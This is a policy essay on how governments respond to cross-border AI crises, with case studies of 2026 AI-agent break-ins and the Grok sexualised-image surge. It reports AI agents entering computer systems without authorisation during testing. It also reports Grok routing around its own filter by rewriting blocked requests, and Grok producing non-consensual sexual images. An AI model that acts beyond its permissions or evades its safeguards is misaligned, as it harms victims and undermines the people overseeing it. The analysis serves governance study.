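# Fragmented national responses to AI crises, and how security and commercial channels can deepen them

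## What a fragmented response to an AI crisis is

A fragmented response to an AI crisis is a set of measures that governments take without shared information, timing or aims, when acting together would have reduced the harm more. The problem starts with how companies sell AI. A model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, usually runs in a few large data centres, and customers in many countries use it over the internet. One fault or one intruder can therefore harm people in all those countries on the same day, while the company and its servers are in one or two of them. Each government then responds using its own laws and sources of information.

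### Incidents and crises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or nearly does. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents an expert group's definitions, reserves "incident" for actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment) and calls an event that could lead to such harm a "hazard". The wider sense is more useful for a cross-border response, because a neighbouring country can still act on a near miss.

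An AI crisis is an AI incident whose harm is serious and spreads faster than ordinary procedures can handle, so leaders must decide under time pressure. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes several forms it could take: financial markets that freeze as AI failures cascade, autonomous weapons that misidentify a target, or a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers that takes down banks, hospitals and food distribution.

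Some grave harms develop too slowly to fit the definition of a crisis. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a disclosure by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Nobody can identify the day this began, and no minister has to decide what to do about it the same day. The paper calls such harms "standing conditions" and proposes that authorities act when the rate of harm changes abnormally, because acting on its mere presence would mean a continuous alert. A sudden jump in the rate could turn a standing condition into a crisis.

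Even AI developers have not settled when an incident becomes an emergency. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the safety frameworks they publish contain no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. One government can therefore treat an event as a crisis while another still handles it as an incident.

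### When difference does harm

National responses to an AI crisis are fragmented when acting together would have reduced the harm more. Countries can have different rules without meeting this test. For example, a country with hardly any psychiatrists may allow chatbots that offer therapy, while one with well-staffed clinics forbids them. Both have good reasons, and neither decision makes patients in the other country worse off. The OECD allowed for such differences by drafting its definitions so that each jurisdiction could choose which incidents and hazards to address. But if criminals are using a stolen model to break into banks, and one country shuts down the copies on its territory while another does not, the criminals move and the banks in both countries stay exposed.

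Gomez and colleagues built something close to a working version of this test. Their procedure uses eight criteria, including whether containing the incident requires international coordination, to sort incidents into those that need a joint international response, those that need only shared warnings or expertise, and those that need nothing from abroad. They classed five of the ten incidents they assessed as needing a joint response, including the mass production of non-consensual sexualised images with the Grok image generator. Two needed only an alert to other countries. In one of these, researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens.

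The remaining three cases were excluded for reasons unrelated to whether coordination would have helped. In an alleged ricin plot, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In a school shooting, AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets was excluded because the procedure defers to existing legal exemptions for military systems. The ten cases were chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so five in ten is not an estimate of how often joint action is necessary.

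The test is also hard to apply after the fact, because nobody can observe the coordinated response that did not happen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, China imposed strict quarantines, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, with early success. When nobody knows what works, such variety lets governments compare results, whereas a common policy based on a wrong guess spreads the mistake to everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues mostly criticize the global response because governments competed for vaccines and traded blame despite a clear mutual interest in controlling the disease. The test should therefore apply to particular measures and to what governments withheld from each other, rather than to the number of policies that differed.

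### Four gaps

An invented case helps show the parts of a fragmented response. A Canadian company sells hospitals in Kenya and Brazil an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The agent orders medicines and runs in a data centre in Malaysia. One Friday it begins to cancel orders for insulin.

**Information.** The company's engineers can see the cancellations in their logs, while Kenya's health ministry knows only that deliveries have stopped. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that for most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost alone in seeing the danger early and has the least reason to report it. The developer also lacks information, because the harm often happens outside its systems, so each side needs the other's evidence to judge the event.

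**Timing.** Brazil suspends the agent on Saturday, and Kenya does so on Tuesday. Slow news explains part of such a delay, but legal definitions can also cause one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without giving a number. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The breach meets neither Californian threshold, but a European regulator could well consider it serious. EU officials might then start work on an event that California officials have no legal reason to act on.

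**Measures.** Brazil hands ordering back to human clerks, Kenya blocks the company's servers, and the two health ministries bid against each other for the same emergency insulin. Each country can justify its own steps. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that organisations which perfect their response plans in isolation may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps that nobody covers. He bases this on emergency planning in other fields, so for AI it is more a reasonable expectation than a finding.

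**Attribution** is the finding, public or private, of who or what caused an incident. Canadian investigators find a faulty software update, while a Kenyan minister blames foreign hackers. The evidence may lie in several places. One of the ten incidents in the stress test was a cluster of influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. National intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues judge that even the pooled data of all AI developers would not have shown it.

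Governments can act before they determine the cause. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours, and they point out that the World Health Organization's outbreak reporting rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Disagreement about the cause does more damage once the remedy depends on the cause. If a faulty update was responsible, the Canadian company can reverse it within hours, but an intruder who still holds valid passwords will come back.

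### Who can stop what

The developer of an AI system has the most precise tools for responding to a crisis. It can correct the model, switch off one function or withdraw the whole service. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the change takes effect everywhere at once. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, because anyone who has downloaded them can run and alter a private copy.

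Canada is the home state here, the country whose law governs the developer. It can compel the company to act if its law gives some authority that power. For the most advanced systems, the home state is nearly always the United States or China, where the leading companies are concentrated. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments generally lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to examine a company's models independently or to force it to disclose what it knows. This weakens the home state's power, because officials who cannot tell what has gone wrong will struggle to write a useful order.

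Malaysia, which hosts the data centre, can have the servers disconnected without the company's help. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, remark that cutting off computing power is easier where the computers are. But disconnecting the servers may also cut off other customers who depend on them, and the company may be able to move the agent to a data centre elsewhere.

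Kenya and Brazil are affected states, countries where the harm occurs, whether or not they have any power over the developer. Often an affected state can only block access to the service or protect its own systems, for instance by disconnecting its hospitals from the agent. It cannot repair the model, and blocking takes away a service the hospitals had come to rely on. Larger states and blocs can have somewhat more leverage. The EU can attach legal duties to the sale of AI in its market, although Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that its rules have so far shaped conduct elsewhere. They also observe that some middle-sized powers control choke points in the supply chain.

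So the country that suffers most may have the weakest tools, and no one has all of them. Mengesha and colleagues offer some early evidence on whether coordination would make up for that. They listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a library of 28 scenarios. International joint action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was the rule that counted only abilities strong enough to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing the deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any ability.

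The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two for each ability, and they call the ranking tentative. Still, the pattern fits the hospital case. A call between Nairobi and Ottawa is worth making in nearly any version of it, but the cancellations stop when somebody in Canada or Malaysia turns the agent off. Much of the value of coordination is in getting the affected state's evidence to that person quickly, and with enough authority that they act on it.

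### The security and commercial channels

No international body is responsible for making that connection. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what is missing: a designated organisation to coordinate responses, standard procedures for reporting incidents across jurisdictions, and technical teams in place before a crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more hopeful, finding that China, the EU and the United States are converging on similar mechanisms, including graded response levels and rapid incident reporting. These similarities would make cooperation easier, but each government could still send incident reports only to its own officials.

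In an emergency, governments therefore use the channels they already have. In the security channel, intelligence, defence, export-control or similar authorities handle the incident. These bodies have secure communications and staff used to acting on incomplete information, and treating a problem as a security matter can release money and powers. By presenting COVID-19 as a security threat, British policymakers could deploy resources that were otherwise unavailable, as Wilkinson and colleagues note.

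Export controls are part of this channel. These laws forbid companies from sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. In AI, they mainly affect the advanced chips used to train and run large models. A government can often change the list or refuse a licence by administrative order, without a new law.

The commercial channel means handling an incident through companies' contracts, product releases and market access, or through trade policy. It can be faster still, because a company needs no treaty to change its own product or close a customer's account. When a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American developer Anthropic, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, Anthropic itself detected and disrupted the campaign. Private firms also led the first response to WannaCry, malicious software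 that in May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.

AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, have ties to both the security and commercial channels. Britain founded the first widely known one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million over two years, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Agreements with leading developers give these institutes access that other public bodies lack, and they test models jointly with their counterparts abroad. They mainly do research and give advice, but Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give them a formal role in crisis response as well.

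Security and commercial channels can help contain an AI crisis, or they can divide the governments facing it. An intelligence service can warn an ally within the hour, but it can also classify evidence that a foreign hospital needs. A company can repair its product for customers in every country at once or put its largest market first. When do these channels contain a crisis, and when do they divide governments?

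## How news of an AI incident reaches governments, and where it stops

A government cannot respond to an AI incident until somebody tells it about the incident. Usually the developer or the victim must first notice the incident, judge how serious it is and decide whom to inform. An authority that receives a report then decides whether to warn other countries, and somebody decides when to tell the public. The news can stop at any of these steps.

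Several break-ins in 2026 show where news of an AI incident stops on its way to governments. In each case, AI agents entered computer systems without permission while developers were training or testing the agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) cover the Google case. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August technical report. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure.

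| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini model gets into three companies' systems during a security test |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out |
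| Late July | Irregular, the Israeli firm that ran the test of Gemini, tells Google and other affected developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests going back to April |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 18 September | Google confirms the May break-ins after a press report |
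| 19 September | The Australian Prime Minister's office learns of the Medicare break-in |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

By the Australian calendar, OpenAI's email reached Australia 83 days after the break-in on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Up to 54 of those days passed before anyone noticed the break-in, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before Australia did. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email had arrived elsewhere in the Australian government.

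### Noticing the break-in

The longest delay came before anybody knew about the break-in. Services Australia had not detected the agent, and at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face announced its own break-in within days, but that attack was much harder to miss. About 700 agents took part in it, according to Simon (2026) in *The Crowd in the Machine*, while in Australia one agent had looked through some files on an ageing portal.

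Developers have better records than victims, but searching them takes work. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, using about 7,000 processors to go through about 50 petabytes of data. It was checking tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the search. It also led Irregular to tell Google about the May break-ins. Anthropic also went through hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the hearing that it had found no Australian cases. One conspicuous attack, which the victim made public, brought to light quieter ones elsewhere, including one on another continent. Without it, OpenAI might still not have found the Medicare break-in in its logs.

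Detecting an agent's actions as they happen shortens this stage most. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. In a later case, this let the company warn the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One quick warning doesn't prove that the new system works, especially as OpenAI was under scrutiny by then. Still, real-time monitoring would have saved more time in June than any reporting law could have.

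### Deciding what to say

When a developer finds an incident, its own staff decide whether outsiders need to know. OpenAI attributed its delay over Medicare to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon added that staff had wanted to contact their technical counterparts because they saw the break-in as a technical matter. This is the company's explanation of its own failure, but it fits the fact that the email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Kwon said the company had since learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

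Google judged its own case differently. It made sure the three companies knew but saw no need for a public announcement, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped in each instance. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google also notified authorities, but does not identify them.

Google's silence probably did other governments little harm. Google learned of the break-ins only in late July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public, and Anthropic described similar failures a few days later. An earlier statement would mainly have shown that the problem extended to another large developer. But Google was judging its own incident, and it based the seriousness on whether damage had occurred. By that standard, a near miss stays private even when disclosing it would help others find the same fault. If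 Irregular had spotted the May break-ins at once and published them, other developers could have checked their test environments before the July attack.

Australian law left OpenAI and Anthropic to decide whether to report an incident, as both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Finding the right recipient

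In principle, a developer could report to its home state, which would then warn the affected state. This would help a company that does not know which foreign official to contact, but it adds another government that could delay the warning. In the Medicare case, the published emails show that OpenAI sent the warning directly, with no sign that the US government passed it on.

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Direct notice is quick and gives the technical details to the people who can repair the system. But each organisation learns only about its own case, and only OpenAI can see them all. A private company that receives a notice may have no reason to forward it to its government. A government that hears of one case cannot tell whether it is a local fault or part of a pattern.

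In Australia the victim was itself a government agency, but OpenAI's email still went unread for about 36 hours. It arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, and staff found it during a daily check of the mailbox. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, with help from specialists who break into systems to find flaws. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline.

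The agency rated the incident "low" in impact. That was fair given what was known, since there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But the rating measured damage to the portal and didn't account for the larger fact that an American company's experimental agent had broken into a foreign government's website without anyone instructing it to. The minister responsible for Services Australia held a formal meeting about the case on Friday, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it on Saturday.

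Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched that year by the government, also heard about the break-in on Saturday, after a ministerial staffer asked whether anyone had consulted it. The agency's head of information security replied that the work so far had focused on verification, mitigation and searching for other traces. His team had handled the break-in competently as a cyber incident, but the specialists in AI behaviour found out nine days after the email.

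High-level personal contact did not get the news to the government sooner either. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's article. If the date is right, OpenAI had known about the break-in for weeks by then, though it is unclear whether Altman himself knew.

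The government then had its own reasons to control the news. On 18 September officials worried that OpenAI might publish before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to say nothing "without mutual agreement". Albanese made the announcement six days later. A short delay gives investigators time to work and avoids a muddled first statement, but it also leaves other countries with no reason to check whether the same agents visited their websites.

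### What governments did next

On the day of the announcement, the government began a rapid review of its arrangements for AI-driven cyber incidents. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered reporting thresholds, how agencies escalate incidents and the duties of AI companies. They also mentioned Australia's part in work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents. The parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

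On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make companies report incidents quickly. The recommendations are more tentative than these plans. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that one is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another is to explore protections for companies that come forward. The protections would resemble Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks.

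In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in September. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it did not begin as a response to the attack.

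The published accounts do not describe any of these governments sharing what they found. Australia released its recommendations but not the review's findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Signals Directorate may have passed some of the findings to foreign partners in confidence. For a country outside these partnerships, the most useful Australian sources are the public hearing and the emails that a minister released at a senator's request. Both exist because parliament wanted to hold the government and OpenAI to account, and neither was meant to warn other countries.

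### What the reporting laws require

A notification duty would take some of these decisions away from the developer. Several jurisdictions already have such a duty for AI incidents or will soon, but the duties differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must report.

| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary code of July 2025; companies can use it to meet binding duties |
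| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving advanced models | 72 hours | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
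| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Cyber incidents above a set severity | Four hours for most network operators; one hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the supervising department and the police | In force since November 2025 |

In China, an incident report can also feed into a wider emergency framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces this framework to the country's Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

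Such a framework could help with the problem at Services Australia, where the people who received the warning did not know who else needed it. The paper expresses less confidence about catastrophic risks. It finds that China's existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that preparation during a model's development is still weak.

These laws probably would not have brought the news to Canberra sooner. SB 53 treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in Australia. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's five-day limit comes closest to applying, because a break-in by an agent could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the EU rules are tied to the European market, while this agent ran on an unreleased model and the victim was Australian. Even a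 report to Brussels would have reached Australia only if somebody in Brussels chose to pass it on.

None of the four sets of rules requires the recipient of a report to warn a foreign country where the harm occurs. SB 53 allows Californian officials to send a report to the federal government or other state agencies, but does not require them to. By contrast, treaties and international health rules require states to notify others of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The United States and China announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents in September, but it would not have helped Australia.

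National systems for reporting AI incidents are still rare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also identifies a clear gap in the cross-border exchange of risk information. Its sample was not meant to represent the world, so the share could well be lower elsewhere.

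A deadline also has limited effect because it normally runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident. If Australia had already had a 72-hour rule and OpenAI had become aware on 12 August, the warning would have arrived by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would have been 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the break-in.

Companies and agencies also miss deadlines. Services Australia, the agency that waited 84 days for OpenAI's email, must by law report serious breaches of personal data to the country's privacy regulator, and it has 30 days to assess suspected ones. A federal audit of 165 breaches it reported over seven years found that it had reported 117 of them 50 days or more after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

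### The case against reporting faster

Faster reporting could strain the agencies that have to check each report. In the Australian case, security staff needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm a single report that was accurate and came with an offer of supporting evidence. Albanese had named three other websites that the agents may have visited. Marles said those contacts appeared to be "entirely normal", with only public information involved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Companies that fear punishment for silence have good reason to report too much. If every developer reported each odd contact as soon as a monitor flagged it, agencies could spend their days on harmless cases and miss the serious one.

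Setting deadlines by severity, as the EU's code does, reduces the load, and so does allowing a first notice of a few lines with the analysis to follow. The EU code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report before its lawyers have settled every fact. None of this helps if the recipient has too few people to read the notices. If a government sets a 24-hour deadline for companies but checks its mailbox only once each working day, a notice can still sit unread over a weekend.

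The other objection, that early reports reveal weaknesses before anyone has repaired them, applies mainly to publication. If a company announces that a named portal has an open flaw, criminals can start looking for it the same day. The objection is much weaker against telling the portal's owner, who cannot close a flaw without knowing about it. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in, and OpenAI had a record of the break-in for at least 34 of them. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. HeadTopics reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the real change is much smaller, a month of private fact-checking is hard to defend.

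Whether to tell foreign governments is harder to judge, because some of them run hacking operations and could use a technical description of an unrepaired flaw. But they don't need that description. Services Australia needed to know exactly how the agent had got in, while a ministry in another country needed to know only that OpenAI's agents had been entering government websites since June, and whom to call, so that it could search its own logs.

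## How the same incident produces different national orders: the Grok images

Governments can see the same facts and still issue different orders. In December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked Grok, a chatbot from the American developer xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly, usually as replies to other people's posts, so officials everywhere could see the harm without waiting for the developer to tell them. By mid-January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain was investigating X, and the European Commission had ordered the company to keep its documents. Grok was still available in most other countries.

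### How many images there were

The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI also owned X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

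The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million posts with images between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million across all the posts. The CCDH total is higher partly because it includes men and children, covers two more days and counts people in underwear or swimwear.

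CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of children rests on 101 pictures in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and guessing a person's age from a picture adds more error. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* points out that the study also could not establish whether the people shown had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexual. The figures therefore measure sexualised images and can't be used as a count of crimes.

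This uncertainty does not explain why governments acted differently. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 53% of a separate sample of 20,000 Grok images, collected between 25 December and 1 January, showed people in minimal attire. Even the New York Times estimate, the most cautious of the totals, works out to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

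### What each government ordered

Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand safeguards. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, according to SoyaCincau (2026), a Malaysian technology site. The regulator found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design, and it blocked Grok on 11 January. Indonesia had blocked it the day before, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* identifies the regulation it used.

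| Authority | Measures in January 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Notices on 3 and 8 January; block on 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, including Section 233 |
| European Commission | Order on 8 January to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026; investigation opened later | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
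| Indonesia's communications ministry | Block on 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Investigation of X opened on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| California's attorney general | Investigation of xAI opened on 14 January, followed by a letter ordering it to stop | State law |

India had also begun investigating by mid-January, and it demanded compliance reports. France widened an existing inquiry and raided X's offices in Paris, while Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Of these measures, only the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks cut off access to the chatbot, while the others demanded information or threatened later consequences.

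### Why the orders differed

A country's powers mostly end at its border. Indonesia could cut off Grok for people in Indonesia, but someone in Brazil could still use it to alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman. The block was therefore also a way to pressure the developer, and the ministry summoned X to explain itself at the same time.

The laws also define the harm differently. Article 9 of the Indonesian regulation requires providers to ensure their systems do not contain, facilitate or disseminate prohibited content. The word "facilitate" lets the ministry act against a tool that makes such images easy to produce. To justify a block, officials only had to show that Grok lacked effective safeguards, which anyone with an account could check.

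Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom had the harder task of finding out whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, made reporting easy and handled the reports well. The answers are in the company's internal records. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke its duties, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply before making a final decision. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation, it could examine images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website, because the Act only partly covers chatbots.

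European law had a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. AI Forensics notes that the Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Grok was also available on X, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had left Grok out of its three annual risk reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has to decide whether Grok fits either description before it can say what X did wrong, whereas the Indonesian ministry could ignore the question.

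American states have relied partly on consumer protection law. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X, along with Grok's developer and the parent company of both, alleging that they had misled customers about what Grok would block. The US Constitution strongly protects speech, which makes it harder to regulate content directly. A false promise about a product is easier to challenge in court, but the states must then prove what the companies told their customers as well as what the chatbot produced.

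Even rules with the same aim can set different timetables. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain and the United States have enacted rules requiring platforms to remove sexual images made without consent within 48 hours, while EU law requires prompt removal but sets no fixed deadline. A company that receives the same complaint from London and Berlin can therefore face a 48-hour deadline only for the one from London.

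Domestic politics also pushed governments toward different responses. Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict rules against online pornography, and Indonesia has prosecuted people who sell sexual content on OnlyFans, Fortune (2026) reports. Blocking Grok was consistent with what their governments already did. An Indonesian official justified the block by referring to real photographs of Indonesian residents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). French authorities opened their investigation after two members of parliament raised the issue. A minister who acts quickly can show voters a result, but gets little credit for protecting women abroad through a joint order. European regulators also faced pressure from Washington to enforce their platform law less strictly.

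Waiting for partners also had drawbacks. At 200,000 images a day, taking a week to agree on a common order could have allowed more than a million additional pictures, and people can copy a picture before anyone removes it. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. A partner might also have needed far longer than a week. Malaysia would have waited at least nine months for Ofcom to reach a decision.

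### What the company changed

X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the time zone. This greatly reduced the number of images, but AI Forensics observed that X had turned the restriction into a source of income instead of removing the capability. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

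The larger change came within the next week, and by 13–14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, from about half at the end of December. On 15 January, European time, X announced two rules, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate images of real people in such clothing, but only where such images are illegal.

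Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that people could still use Grok's own app and website to make sexual content in private. In February, Reuters reporters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Virginia's investigators later found that when Grok blocked a request, it identified the words that had triggered the filter, then drafted a replacement and carried it out, according to the state's complaint. X maintains that users deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. Some may have, but AI Forensics found that simple requests had been enough in December.

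The Vibes reported that Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed at a meeting that safeguards were in place. Malaysia said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia's block was still in force on 27 January. Its communications minister wanted certainty that Grok complied before restoring access, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026).

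The slower proceedings have produced some results but no verdict. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now determine whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content and complaints. It had meanwhile persuaded the developer to make changes that Ofcom may not have had the power to order. People with British internet addresses can no longer use the separate Grok service to make, view or share pornographic images. The developer had also told Ofcom in January that it was blocking images of real people in revealing clothes on that service, though the Reuters test a few weeks later casts doubt on how well this worked.

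The Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, but by then the EU had changed the law. Since 2 December, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* explains that the ban also applies to systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use. This should include Grok's own app and website, which the platform law did not cover. The EU took eleven months to close this gap, which is quick for legislation, but most of the incident's known images were produced in under two weeks.

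### Did separate orders fail?

Just Security argues that nobody effectively stopped Grok, and that doing so would have required governments to work together. It says xAI did the minimum in each country because no international standard required more.

This is too pessimistic about what happened on X. The rule against editing pictures of real people applied worldwide, including in countries that had taken no action. The share of revealing images had already dropped sharply by 14 January, within two weeks of the first investigation. X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images. National pressure is the most plausible explanation for why the company still changed course.

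The evidence cannot show which government's action had the most effect, or how much the press and the victims contributed. California opened its investigation on 14 January, too late to explain the fall that researchers measured on 13 and 14 January. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks and the British investigation came early enough to have contributed, but so did widespread public anger. The governments' separate actions could add up without a shared order, because each gave the company another market or legal case to worry about.

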